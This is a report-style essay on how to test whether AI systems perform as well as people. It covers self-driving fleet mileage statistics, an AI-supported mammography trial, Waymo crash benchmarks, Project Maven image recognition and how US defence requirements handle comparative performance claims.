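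Kalra and Paddock treat each mile as a trial. If R is the chance of driving one mile without a death, the chance of driving n miles without one is Rⁿ, and doing so gives confidence C = 1 − Rⁿ that the cars are at least that reliable. Solving for n gives n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R). With C at 95 per cent and R at 99.9999989 per cent, n is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

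Real fleets will have some fatal crashes, so Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was 20 per cent safer than people. The formula resembles the one for two proportions:

n = λ [(zα + zβ) / (H − λ)]²

H is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and λ is the fleet's rate of 0.872, which is 20 per cent lower. With 95 per cent confidence and 80 per cent power, n, the distance the fleet must drive, is about 11 billion miles. Leaving out zβ, the term for power, reduces this to 5 billion, but the test would then have only a 50 per cent chance of detecting a real 20 per cent improvement. For a 5 per cent improvement, the distance rises to 215 billion miles. Comparing injury or crash rates takes far fewer miles because injuries and crashes are more common than deaths.

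| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than people, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| 20 per cent better than people, with 80 per cent power | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

They also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to measure its death rate to within 20 per cent. This takes (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths at 95 per cent confidence, and a fleet with the human death rate would drive 8.8 billion miles before causing that many.

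The blog Driverless Future argued that RAND's calculation should count fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people, and arrived at 291 million miles. This is right in principle but changes the answer by only 6 per cent. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objected that RAND's and similar estimates rest on the normal distribution (the bell curve), which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The 275 million figure doesn't use the normal distribution, and a fleet that drove the 5 or 11 billion miles would have about 43 or 99 deaths, enough for the approximation to work fairly well. The objection is stronger for very safe cars. For a fleet with 90 per cent fewer deaths than human drivers, the formula gives about 70 million miles, which can't be right when even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million.

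Kalra and Paddock mention that a non-inferiority test might need fewer miles if the public accepted cars that might be slightly worse than people but were probably better. By their formula, if the cars are truly 20 per cent safer and the margin allows them to be 10 per cent worse, the distance falls from 11 billion miles to about 5 billion, which is still far too many for a test before release.

They also treat the human rate as fixed, although it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars improved. A fleet tested for decades against the 2013 rate would be held to an outdated standard. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't establish safety by test driving alone and recommend adding simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies.

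### The Swedish mammography trial

A Swedish breast-screening trial used a non-inferiority margin with real patients. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,915 women who joined between April 2021 and December 2022. The trial randomly assigned 53,043 of them to screening with AI and 52,872 to the usual method, in which two radiologists read each scan (*Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, The ASCO Post). In the AI group, software scored each scan to decide whether one radiologist or two should read it, and helped them spot cancers. The trial therefore compared radiologists using AI with pairs of radiologists working without it, and did not test the AI alone.

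The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect but doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. This partly solves the ground-truth problem, because many of the cancers that the radiologists missed become apparent later. The protocol's 20 per cent margin allowed the AI group's rate to be up to 1.2 times the other group's.

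There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit is just below 1.2, so AI-supported screening was non-inferior. The interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that it was superior. The evidence of a match is the upper limit of 1.18 rather than the p-value of 0.41 for the difference, because a much smaller trial could easily have produced the same p-value with an upper limit of 3.

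The trial succeeded more narrowly than its size suggests. The rates correspond to only about 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other, so the confidence interval is wide. If the rates had been identical, its upper end would have been about 1.34 and the trial would have failed. The AI group had to do roughly 11 per cent better than the other group to show that it was not 20 per cent worse. By the formula for two proportions, a trial would need about 220,000 women per group to have an 80 per cent chance of success for a system that exactly matches two radiologists, at the one-sided error rate of 2.5 per cent that a 95 per cent confidence interval implies.

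Other measures support the AI more clearly. Gommers and colleagues found that screening detected 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI and 73.8 per cent without (p = 0.031). In both groups, 98.5 per cent of healthy women got a correct all-clear, so the higher detection rate didn't come from more false alarms. It is still weaker evidence of benefit than fewer interval cancers would be, because some cancers that screening finds would never have caused illness, and finding more of those raises the detection rate without helping anyone.

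An earlier analysis shows that whether the evidence is strong enough depends on the claim. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, screening among the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, with a p-value of 0.052. This narrowly missed the usual standard for showing an improvement, but it was good evidence that detection had not fallen, and the trial's researchers presented it that way.

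Large trials also take so long that the product may change before the results appear. The Swedish trial used version 1.7 of its AI software, which sent scans with the top score of 10 to two radiologists and the rest to one. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on past scans. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 per cent, but did no better on interval cancers (44.5 per cent, compared with 45.0 for the older version). The update probably does no harm, but a hospital that installs it is relying on this smaller kind of study as well as the trial.

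### Waymo's crash rates against human benchmarks

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has no control group. It compares its cars with police records of crashes by human drivers in the same areas. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo gives these rates per million miles:

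| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Chance can't explain gaps this large. The last row corresponds to about three crashes where the benchmark predicts 58, and even allowing for the uncertainty in such a small count, the reduction is at least 85 per cent. As *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) points out, a bigger true difference takes fewer miles to show. If the human injury rate is 3.77 per million miles, a test that allowed at most two injury crashes in 2 million miles would pass a fleet as safe as Waymo's about 85 per cent of the time and a fleet no better than people only 2 per cent of the time.

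Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) says that Waymo's mileage is tiny compared with the 3 trillion miles Americans drive each year, which limits direct comparison. Waymo's position is stronger, at least for injuries, because the precision of the comparison depends mainly on the smaller of the two samples. The more serious disputes are about whether the human benchmark is fair.

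Waymo must report any contact that causes damage or injury, however slight. In 41 per cent of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed the speed of the vehicles involved by less than 1 mile an hour. People often don't report crashes, and the US road safety regulator estimates that police never hear of 32 per cent of those that cause injuries. Waymo raises the human injury rate to 3.77 to allow for this, which implies a reported rate of about 2.56. Waymo's own rate is 82 per cent lower than the adjusted figure and would still be 74 per cent lower than the reported one. Waymo makes no such adjustment for airbags or serious injuries, which probably favours the human drivers slightly.

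The benchmark also has to cover similar roads. It includes only passenger vehicles on the types of road that Waymo uses and leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles for a comparison. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. Late-night driving is riskier, but Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. None of its cities has much snow.

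Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. When two human drivers collide, that is one crash but two crashed vehicles, and when a driverless car hits a human-driven one, each side's count goes up by one vehicle. In 2022, US police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing Waymo's crashed-vehicle rate with the human crash rate would therefore make Waymo look much worse than it is.

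Independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, handled unreported crashes the opposite way. They left the human figures alone and removed driverless crashes that a reasonable person wouldn't have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that only 22 per cent of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars remained. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. With 64 crashes, the true reduction is probably between 60 and 76 per cent.

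The institute found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The city results agree less well. In San Francisco, the institute found 35 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes, while Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes. The two figures cover different years and different kinds of crash, so both may be right, but a city would judge the cars very differently depending on which one it used. In Austin, the institute found 4 per cent more crashes than human drivers had, but the sample was too small to mean much.

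Driverless cars also have an advantage unrelated to how they drive, because there is often nobody in them to get hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined federal crash reports from several driverless operators and found that 52 per cent of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Someone was hurt in 28 per cent of the driverless crashes in the comparison and 66 per cent of the human ones. When Jang counted only driverless cars with someone inside, the driverless figure rose to 44 per cent, so empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the gap. That gap is in injuries per crash, so the 42 per cent can't simply be subtracted from Waymo's 82 per cent injury figure, which also depends on how often cars crash. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes are also down by 82 per cent. That seems a good answer for crashes in general,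 but empty cars probably still account for some of the drop in injuries.

Critics also argue, Infobae reports, that the average human-driven fleet includes old cars and distracted drivers, so beating it may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo says it measures its effect on the roads as they are now, which is a reasonable choice for a city deciding whether to admit the cars. It also cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than newer human-driven cars and 92 per cent fewer than the whole human-driven fleet. Newer cars would have better brakes and sensors, so this is evidence against the critics' explanation, although Waymo took part in the research.

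Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistical test of fatal crashes alone. Its 271 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths and uses a national rate that includes freeways and motorcycles. Waymo decides whether to approve new software from simulations, tests and a written safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable), and only afterwards uses crash rates to check whether the decision was right.

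## Why might a machine that matched people in tests fall short in use?

A large enough trial can show that a machine matches people on scenes like those in the trial. The buyer also wants to know how it will do on other scenes, next winter and perhaps in another country. Testers routinely infer from a short test how a person will do in new conditions. For example, a driving examiner watches a candidate for a few miles, and the licence then covers roads that neither of them has seen.

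### What a driving test leaves out

In *Using a Driving Test as a Safety Metric* (2020), Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, explains why a driving test works for people. The examiner checks eyesight, knowledge of the rules and basic skills such as parallel parking, but hardly any candidate has to deal with a burst tyre or failed brakes. Candidates must also show a birth certificate, so even a 12-year-old who drives superbly doesn't get a licence. Koopman counts this as part of the test, because being a 16-year-old human stands in for abilities that the examiner never checks, such as becoming more cautious when something looks odd, or deciding whether to cross a double yellow line to get round a broken-down lorry.

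Marksmanship tests measure only hits, and the army assumes that the soldier can tell an enemy from a child with a stick. If a machine gets the same score, the buyer knows only that it can hit targets.

Anyone who generalises from a test relies on some idea of what caused the result. Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, point out that people have a fairly good model of how other people make decisions, which they call common sense. Testers have no such model for most learned systems. Their example is a self-driving car trained in places where the ground rises at the edge of the road, as at a kerb. The car may learn to look for the rise and pass every test there. On a mountain road, it finds no rise at the cliff edge and drives off. The car is applying the same rule as before, so more tests on roads with kerbs would have made the testers more confident without revealing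 the fault.

Porter and colleagues advise testers to look for behaviour they failed to predict, even when it is good, because it shows that the testers have misunderstood how the system decides. A unit can plan around a known weakness, such as a detector that works poorly in fog.

### Tate and Sparrow's four conditions

Testers can't test every condition with ordinary equipment either. A car tyre has to grip on many surfaces, wet and dry, hot and cold. Engineers test a small number of well-chosen combinations and use statistics to infer the rest, a method called design of experiments. *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems* (Tate and Sparrow, 2018) gives four conditions for this to work. The table applies them to a tyre and to a learned target detector.

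| Condition | Car tyre | Learned target detector |
|---|---|---|
| Testers know which factors matter | Physics identifies them, such as surface, water and temperature | It may depend on shadows or the camera's colour balance without anyone knowing |
| There are not too many factors | A handful | Twenty yes-or-no features of a scene give over a million combinations |
| Performance changes smoothly between test points | Grip at 15°C is between grip at 10°C and at 20°C | It may find a vehicle at 800 and 1,000 metres but miss it at 900 |
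| Testers know where to expect abrupt changes | Near freezing, or at the speed where the tyre starts to skim over water | No theory says where to look |

The first condition fails because training, rather than an engineer, determines which features of a picture the detector uses. These factors can also interact. A camouflage net may affect a learned detector only in low sun, and testers who vary one factor at a time will miss that. The number of factors would matter less if each had a separate effect, because testers could then screen twenty of them in a few dozen trials. Engineers can manage abrupt changes in tyres because they know to run extra tests near freezing. Bridge designers can calculate a load before anyone builds the bridge, but Tate and Sparrow see no comparable theory that predicts performance from an algorithm and its training data.

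The paper claims only that at least one of the four conditions will generally fail for autonomous systems, and it doesn't measure how often each one fails. Some learned systems probably come close to meeting all four. For example, a detector that looks for one type of lorry through a fixed camera at a factory gate faces little variation, so a modest set of test images may represent its work quite well.

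### Proving that something will never happen

Most military requirements describe what a system must do. Tate and Sparrow call prohibitions on what it must not do negative requirements. Safety certification for a rifle covers a few of these, such as that it must not explode in the user's face, burn the user in normal operation, or fire anywhere except where the user aims it. Certification doesn't cover the risk that the user will fire at friendly troops, which armies manage by screening and training soldiers. Tate and Sparrow point out that in an autonomous weapon, the designers have to manage that risk.

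Requirements that a system never do something are much harder to verify than requirements that it be able to do something. Hitting a six-inch target at 400 metres shows that a marksman can do it, but no number of trials can show that something will never happen. Armies don't try to demonstrate that an infantryman will never shoot a civilian, by accident or on purpose. Tate and Sparrow think an autonomous system may well require convincing evidence that it never will. In practice this means reasonable confidence rather than proof, though the confidence has to extend to dangers that nobody has identified. Programme managers are more used to tracking known risks with about a 5 per cent chance of happening.

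A supplier could fairly call this a double standard. Suppose soldiers shoot a civilian in one encounter out of 10,000 and the machine does so in one out of 50,000. A buyer who keeps the soldiers because the machine must "never" shoot a civilian will have five civilians shot over 50,000 encounters instead of one. But the buyer would need to know both rates to make this comparison. Few armies are likely to have counted encounters so carefully, and measuring the machine's rate would take a very long trial. Without the rates, confidence in a soldier comes from selection, supervised training, the threat of a court martial and long experience of other soldiers, hardly any of which carries over to a machine. The buyer can therefore hold both to the same standard and still need more test evidence for the machine.

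Tate and Sparrow borrow their remedy from the philosopher Karl Popper. They count a system as dependable to the extent that testers have tried as hard as possible to show that it isn't, and have failed. Testers of a sentry robot might dress as shepherds and carry long sticks at dusk. This seems more likely to find dangerous behaviour than testing a fixed list of scenes, but "as hard as possible" is no more precise than "as well as a human". A contract would still have to specify how many testers try, for how long and with what access to the system.

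### Small changes and equal scores

Small changes in the input can matter a great deal, as they did for early software from Project Maven. The Pentagon started the project in 2017 to pick out objects in drone video. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about it, described the software's first use in Somalia to Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. The software assessed each frame separately, so it might detect an object in one frame and lose it in the next. The markings on the screen flickered, and the analysts soon stopped using it.

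At 25 frames a second, a detector that finds a lorry in 90 per cent of video frames misses it in two or three frames every second. A person who has spotted the lorry doesn't lose it in the next frame, which is nearly identical. A test that counts frames would still give the detector 90 per cent. The think tank CNAS warns in *Safe and Effective* (2025) that technical measures of this kind may not correlate directly with performance in operations.

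Testers can look for such sensitivity by changing one thing in a picture and comparing the answers. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) lists this among the common stress tests for learned models, along with separate scores for subgroups and tests on data from elsewhere. The test team should count changed answers as well as compare scores. If a machine gets 900 of 1,000 pictures right, and a slight change of contrast turns 40 right answers wrong and 40 wrong answers right, its score is still 90 per cent.

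Two models can also have the same test score and behave differently in use. Researchers call this *underspecification*, because many different models satisfy the training task equally well and the task doesn't determine which one the developer gets. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) measured the effect in speech recognition. The researchers took six copies of one existing model and trained each further on the same 460 hours of audiobook recordings, varying only the random seed, a number that controls such things as the order of the recordings.

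The six versions' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on audiobook recordings held back from training, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a separate collection of speech from many different people. A buyer who tested on audiobooks and picked the top scorer would have chosen the version that did worst on Common Voice.

When Ginjala and colleagues enlarged their accent test from 2,333 recordings to 8,998, the sampling uncertainty in the gap between accent groups fell to a ninth, but the variation between training runs hardly changed. Training on 960 hours of more varied data helped more, making the random seed matter less on most measures, though it still had an effect. A larger model trained with three seeds had the same problem, with a spread of 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice. These results cover one family of models working in English, and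 six runs give only a rough estimate of the spread.

The buyer should therefore test the exact version it will receive, on material from the place where the system will be used. To check a supplier's claim about its training method or next year's version, the buyer needs results from several training runs. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) makes a similar point about medical imaging, using simulations to estimate how much more evidence is needed to claim that one model outperforms another when results vary between random seeds.

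### Project Maven in the desert and the snow

Few public figures compare military image recognition with human analysts. The best known come from a Bloomberg report of February 2024 about Maven. According to the summary in *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time in tests, while analysts working with the army's 18th Airborne Corps were correct 84 per cent of the time. Maven's training data emphasised deserts, and its success rate fell in other terrain. The summary doesn't give the number of images, the false-alarm rate or the analysts' score outside deserts, so we can't tell how much of the 24-point gap came from terrain.

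Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives an older, higher figure of about 80 per cent accuracy a week into combat trials in the Middle East, which began in December 2017. The difference doesn't mean that Maven got worse, because the early algorithm looked for people, vehicles and buildings in video from one type of drone, while the later system also had to find military equipment in satellite images.

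The clearest example of good test performance failing to transfer to use comes without performance figures. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an exercise in North Carolina in the summer of 2020, in which an AI program searched satellite images and correctly identified a decommissioned tank. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the AI did poorly at first because nobody had adapted it to Ukraine, to snow or to tanks, according to Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (2026). Finding one tank in an exercise at home had been weak evidence of how the AI would perform in a snowy war zone. But the Americans quickly improved it by collecting more satellite images and having companies retrain the algorithms overnight on the column of tanks heading for Kyiv, after which they began to find targets.

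The 60 per cent figure is now out of date. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the software platform that grew out of the project has improved dramatically since 2024. The paper gives no new detection rate, and it describes the whole platform rather than its image recognition. GZERO Media (2026) reported in May that algorithms trained in one environment fail in another, but it also gave no figures. The Pentagon could provide these figures by testing analysts and the current software on the same images from desert, forest, snow and city, and publishing both scores for each environment.

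### Retraining, adversaries and a moving baseline

Ordinary equipment can go through component tests, system tests and operational tests once, in that order. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) argues that AI systems can't, partly because their behaviour changes whenever developers update the training data. If developers retrain a system overnight, analysts may be using software the next morning that nobody has tested in the field. The 2017 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, quoted by Tate and Sparrow, called for new tests after any change made to a system since its first operational test, to make sure that critical safety features still worked.

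Retraining can also make a system worse at something it used to do well. Suppose retraining a detector for snow raises its score there from 50 to 80 per cent but lowers its score in the desert from 85 to 75. If people score 82 per cent in both places and the detector may score up to 5 points lower, it used to pass in the desert and fail in snow, and now does the opposite. By contrast, a soldier who trains in snow doesn't usually get worse at recognising tanks in the desert.

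The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter of advice to the US Air Force, calls for checks on each retrained model under both old and new conditions. One easy way to do this is to keep the recordings and human scores from the first acceptance test and run every new version on the same recordings. The test team should keep some recordings secret so that developers can't tune the system to them.

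A model that nobody retrains tends to become less accurate as vehicles, paint and seasons change. An adversary can deliberately speed up this decline. Porter and colleagues suggest comparing how quickly an adversary can find new ways to exploit a system with how quickly its owner can counter them.

Suppose a machine normally finds 85 per cent of vehicles, but only 50 per cent while the enemy has a trick that works. People find 80 per cent throughout. After each fix, the enemy needs three weeks to invent a new trick. If the owner takes two weeks to notice the trick, retrain the machine and test it again, the trick works for two weeks out of every five and the machine averages 71 per cent. If the owner takes three days, the average is about 81 per cent. Whether the machine matches people therefore depends on how fast the owner's engineers work, which an acceptance test of the machine alone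 doesn't measure. The example favours people by holding their rate at 80 per cent, since decoys fool them too.

The human baseline also changes over time. CSIS quotes an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using Maven Smart System matched the performance of the Iraq war's targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 people. The comparison may favor the software because it sets exercises against a real war. Even so, a requirement to perform "as well as the targeting staff" would have meant something very different in 2003 than in 2024. The contract should therefore specify the baseline's date and staffing as well as its tools.

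### People fail in unfamiliar conditions too

People don't reliably cope with conditions they haven't trained for either, as the human planners in the Air Force's third sprint showed. The machine also sometimes detects things people miss. In Somalia, Maven sent someone to help the analysts adjust the software they had abandoned. Manson told Hendrix that an algorithm later spotted a person hiding in the bushes whom no human had seen.

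Driverless cars are the best evidence for this reply. Koopman wrote in 2020 that it was unclear how to establish that a car had the judgement of a 16-year-old. Waymo's cars have since had far fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark Waymo uses, although they drove in places with little snow. That record supports Koopman's view that a driving test is not enough, because the evidence came from years on the road. But it also shows that a machine can do very well even if nobody has measured the maturity of its judgement.

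One remaining difference is that commanders know roughly how people fail when they are tired or lost, and a lost soldier can ask for help. Koopman says people are moderately good at knowing when they are unsure, and machine learning is notoriously bad at it. He cites no measurements, and the remark is six years old. A buyer can check it by mixing unfamiliar scenes into the test and counting how often people and the machine signal uncertainty.

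### What field monitoring can and cannot show

The buyer can also keep measuring after delivery. The National Academies consider it certain that deployed models will encounter conditions missing from their training data. They want military platforms to record sensor data so that engineers can notice when a model performs differently than expected and retrain it. Some self-driving systems save recordings selectively when the AI and the driver disagree, which leaves people less data to review. Many commercial monitoring tools are designed for a fast, constant connection, which a forward unit in a war often won't have.

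False alarms are fairly easy to monitor, because somebody goes to look and finds nothing, but a missed vehicle leaves no record unless someone or something else detected it. Suppose the machine correctly reports 800 vehicles in a year and a second sensor reports 500, of which the machine also found 400. Finding 400 of those 500 implies that the machine detects 80 per cent of vehicles, and that about 1,000 passed in total. But if another 200 passed under camouflage nets that defeated both sensors, the machine found 800 out of 1,200, or 67 per cent.

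Monitoring also takes time. If the detection rate falls from 90 to 80 per cent and the unit can check 20 vehicles a week, it needs about 70 checks, or three and a half weeks, to have a good chance of confirming the fall. A supplier who retrains the model every week will have replaced it three times by then. Monitoring may not reveal a rare, serious failure until it causes an accident.

Even an accurate field score doesn't show whether people would have done better, because they no longer do the job. Porter and colleagues suggest handling difficult systems as hospitals handle junior doctors. The buyer first approves the least risky capability, for use under supervision, while the system records what it would have done with the riskier ones. If people are still doing that riskier work, the buyer can compare their decisions with the machine's on real cases, without anyone's safety depending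 on the machine. This works well for single judgements, such as whether a vehicle is a tank, but less well for a series of decisions. If an officer sends a patrol left and the machine would have sent it right, nobody learns what would have happened had the patrol gone right.

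## How have defence requirements processes dealt with the problem?

The Pentagon set up the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS) in 2003 and abolished it in August 2025. Under JCIDS, a US military requirement went through set stages, from a written need to a trial with troops. At each stage, someone could replace "as well as a human" with a number or leave that to the people at the next stage.

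### From a written need to a trial with troops

Suppose an army's lookouts find 80 per cent of the vehicles that pass their posts, and the army wants a camera system to do their job. The table shows how this invented requirement would move through the former process.

| Stage | Purpose | What it might contain for the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Initial capabilities document | Describes a gap between what forces can do and what they need to do | "Posts must detect vehicles at least as well as trained lookouts" |
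| Capability development document | Sets key performance parameters (KPPs) and lesser measures for the chosen solution | Threshold 80 per cent of vehicles, objective 90 |
| Contract specification | Tells the supplier what to deliver and how the buyer will check it | 80 per cent of armoured vehicles at 500 to 2,000 metres, with at most one false report every ten minutes |
| Developmental test | Finds faults and checks the specification | Engineers run recorded video through the software, then drive vehicles past the camera |
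| Operational test | Finds out whether ordinary troops can do the mission with the system | A unit guards its posts for two weeks while other soldiers try to slip past |

The comparison does little harm in the initial document, because its purpose is to describe a shortfall. Before the next document was written, analysts normally compared possible solutions in a study called an analysis of alternatives. DOT&E's *Baseline Evaluation Guidance 3.0* recommends using such studies to help estimate how the existing force would perform in field trials and choose the conditions to test. This stage was therefore a good time to measure the lookouts' performance.

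The capability development document had to include the number, because a key performance parameter (KPP) needs a threshold. It was also the last document in which the people responsible for the mission described what they wanted. If it still contained the phrase "as well as trained lookouts", the programme office had to turn the phrase into a number for the contract. If the office copied the phrase instead, the test team had to choose the lookouts and the required score after the product was finished.

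The phrase could easily get that far because each document relied on the earlier ones. *TEMP Guide 2.1* (2013), which covers the master plan for a programme's tests, tells planners to cite the initial and development documents, the programme baseline and the concept of operations on which the plan is based. It also has an appendix on the design of experiments. A planner could work out how many trials were needed to test a threshold of 80 per cent, but had nothing to calculate from if the documents contained only a comparison.

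A figure for human performance can change meaning when someone copies it into a specification. Suppose each passing vehicle gives the camera ten independent chances to detect it. Software that succeeds on only 15 per cent of those chances will still detect 80 per cent of the vehicles (1 − 0.85¹⁰ = 0.80). A specification that demands success on 80 per cent of chances is therefore far stricter than the lookouts' record of detecting 80 per cent of vehicles, and it might rule out a camera that matches them. Whoever writes the specification has to know whether the original figure was a percentage of chances or of vehicles.

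Operational testers also look beyond the KPPs, because they report on whether a unit can carry out its mission with the system. The camera might find 80 per cent of vehicles and still fail operational testing, for example because soldiers switch it off after five false alarms in a night.

The Department of Defense's AI guidebook lists four KPPs that were mandatory under JCIDS: force protection, system survivability, sustainment and energy. Interoperability and exportability were also mandatory attributes. None of these six requirements covers how well a system perceives or decides, so a programme buying a target detector had to write its own KPP for detection performance.

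The standard list fitted AI poorly. Its sustainment KPP, for example, concerned whether enough equipment would be ready for missions, which depends on things like spare parts and repairs. A detector could count as ready by this measure but be useless because the enemy had repainted its vehicles. The department acknowledges that AI needs monitoring and repeated testing to keep working after delivery, and that the amount of testing could be substantial.

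### What the AI guidebook asks of requirement writers and testers

Besides warning about comparative requirements, the February 2025 guidebook advises against making AI an explicit capability requirement, because the Department of Defense treats the use of AI as a design choice. The army in the example needs to know about passing vehicles. A requirement for "an AI system that detects vehicles as well as lookouts" would exclude a pressure sensor under the road, which might do the job better and would be easier to test.

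Testers traditionally checked that a requirement was testable in principle. For AI, the department wants them to check that the necessary tests are also feasible and affordable, because a model's sensitivity to small changes may require a great many trials. The 445 trials calculated earlier for a 5-point margin would take about 22 days on a range that allows 20 vehicle runs a day. Testing under ten sets of conditions would take about 222 days, not counting runs repeated because of equipment failures. Whoever writes a requirement such as "in all weathers" should know this while the wording can still be changed.

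The amount of testing needed can also affect the choice of design. The department generally expects machine learning to need more extensive testing than software with rules that people wrote. If a learned detector would find 3 per cent more vehicles but take an extra year to test, the buyer may reasonably prefer the simpler design. Records of how a model performed during development can reduce the number of new tests, but suppliers often regard them as trade secrets. The department therefore suggests that programmes could sometimes invite bids with different levels of data sharing, so that the buyer can see how withholding data affects the cost.

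Thresholds are defined as minimum acceptable values, but under the guidebook the department would let a programme offset a shortfall on one threshold with a surplus elsewhere. This applies if testers know the system's performance in enough detail and the mission still succeeds.

Suppose the camera must detect a vehicle at 2,000 metres and report it within 10 seconds. The delivered system detects it at only 1,900 metres but reports it in 3 seconds. If the vehicle approaches at 20 metres a second, a system that just meets both thresholds reports it when it is 1,800 metres away, while the delivered system reports it at 1,840 metres. The guards get slightly more warning even though the delivered system missed the range threshold. At 10 metres a second, the distances are 1,900 and 1,870 metres, so the guards get less. The two systems give equal warning at about 14 metres a second, or 51 kilometres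 an hour, so the trade makes sense only if the guards worry mainly about faster vehicles.

This flexibility seems sensible, but it weakens the threshold as an acceptance criterion. A rival bidder who spent money on reaching 2,000 metres could fairly complain. The trade also requires separate measurements of range and time, which "as well as a lookout" doesn't provide.

### ATLAS and the threefold speed requirement

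The US Army used a comparative requirement for its Advanced Targeting and Lethality Aided System (ATLAS), which helps the crews of armoured vehicles find and engage targets. In 2019, the Army asked industry for a system that could acquire, identify and engage targets at least three times faster than the manual process. The system's algorithms search video from infrared cameras for possible targets, and the operator can select the next target by touching a screen (Breaking Defense, 2020).

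This requirement was better than "as well as humans" because it named a task, a measure and a multiple. But it did not specify which crew's manual time would be the baseline, under what conditions that time would be measured, or how many mistakes the faster crew could make.

The threefold figure soon became a description of what the system did. In the Army video *The Advanced Targeting and Lethality Aided System (ATLAS)*, Thompson (2020) says the system lets crews engage three targets in the time they would normally need for one. That same autumn, reporters saw the prototype at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. According to C4ISRNET's *How the Army plans to revolutionize tanks with artificial intelligence* (2020), officials there declined to say how much faster it was than a traditional tank crew, although a demonstration video included the three-for-one claim.

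Breaking Defense explains that the event at Aberdeen was a "Soldier Touch Point", at which troops try new equipment early, when changes are easier and cheaper, and that formal developmental tests come much later. The threefold figure is therefore better evidence of what the Army wanted than of what ATLAS achieved.

A test of the requirement would have to account for the parts of an engagement that software doesn't speed up. Suppose a crew takes 30 seconds per target, 18 to find and identify it and 12 to decide, aim and fire. If software reduced the 18 seconds to nothing, the crew would still need 12 seconds, making it only 2.5 times faster. To be three times faster, the crew would have to cut another 2 seconds from those 12, which include the gunner's last check that the target is an enemy. A requirement for speed alone rewards skipping that check, so it also needs a limit on wrong identifications,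 such as no more than the same crews make without the software.

The two sides also have to agree how to average the times. Suppose a crew takes 10 seconds for an easy target and 60 for a hard one by hand, and 6 and 15 seconds with the system. The total falls from 70 seconds to 21, which is 3.3 times faster, so the system passes. If they instead average the speedups on the two targets, 1.7 and 4 times, they get 2.8 and the system fails. The supplier will prefer the total, since it gives more weight to the slow engagements where software helps most.

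A requirement written as a multiple of a baseline also changes when the baseline does. If better sights cut the manual time from 30 seconds to 24 while the supplier is at work, the required time drops from 10 seconds to 8. Writing "10 seconds, which is a third of the time that 20 trained crews took in 2019" would have fixed the number and recorded the reason for it.

### Testing a new system beside an old one

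Operational testers have long compared new equipment with what it replaces. The comparison is easiest when both are machines that can face exactly the same events. In an example from DOT&E, the Navy wanted to replace the guidance section of a heavyweight torpedo. Testers connected the real electronics to a simulation and ran the old and new versions through identical scenarios. They then ran a limited number of trials in the water to check the simulation and the weapon's suitability.

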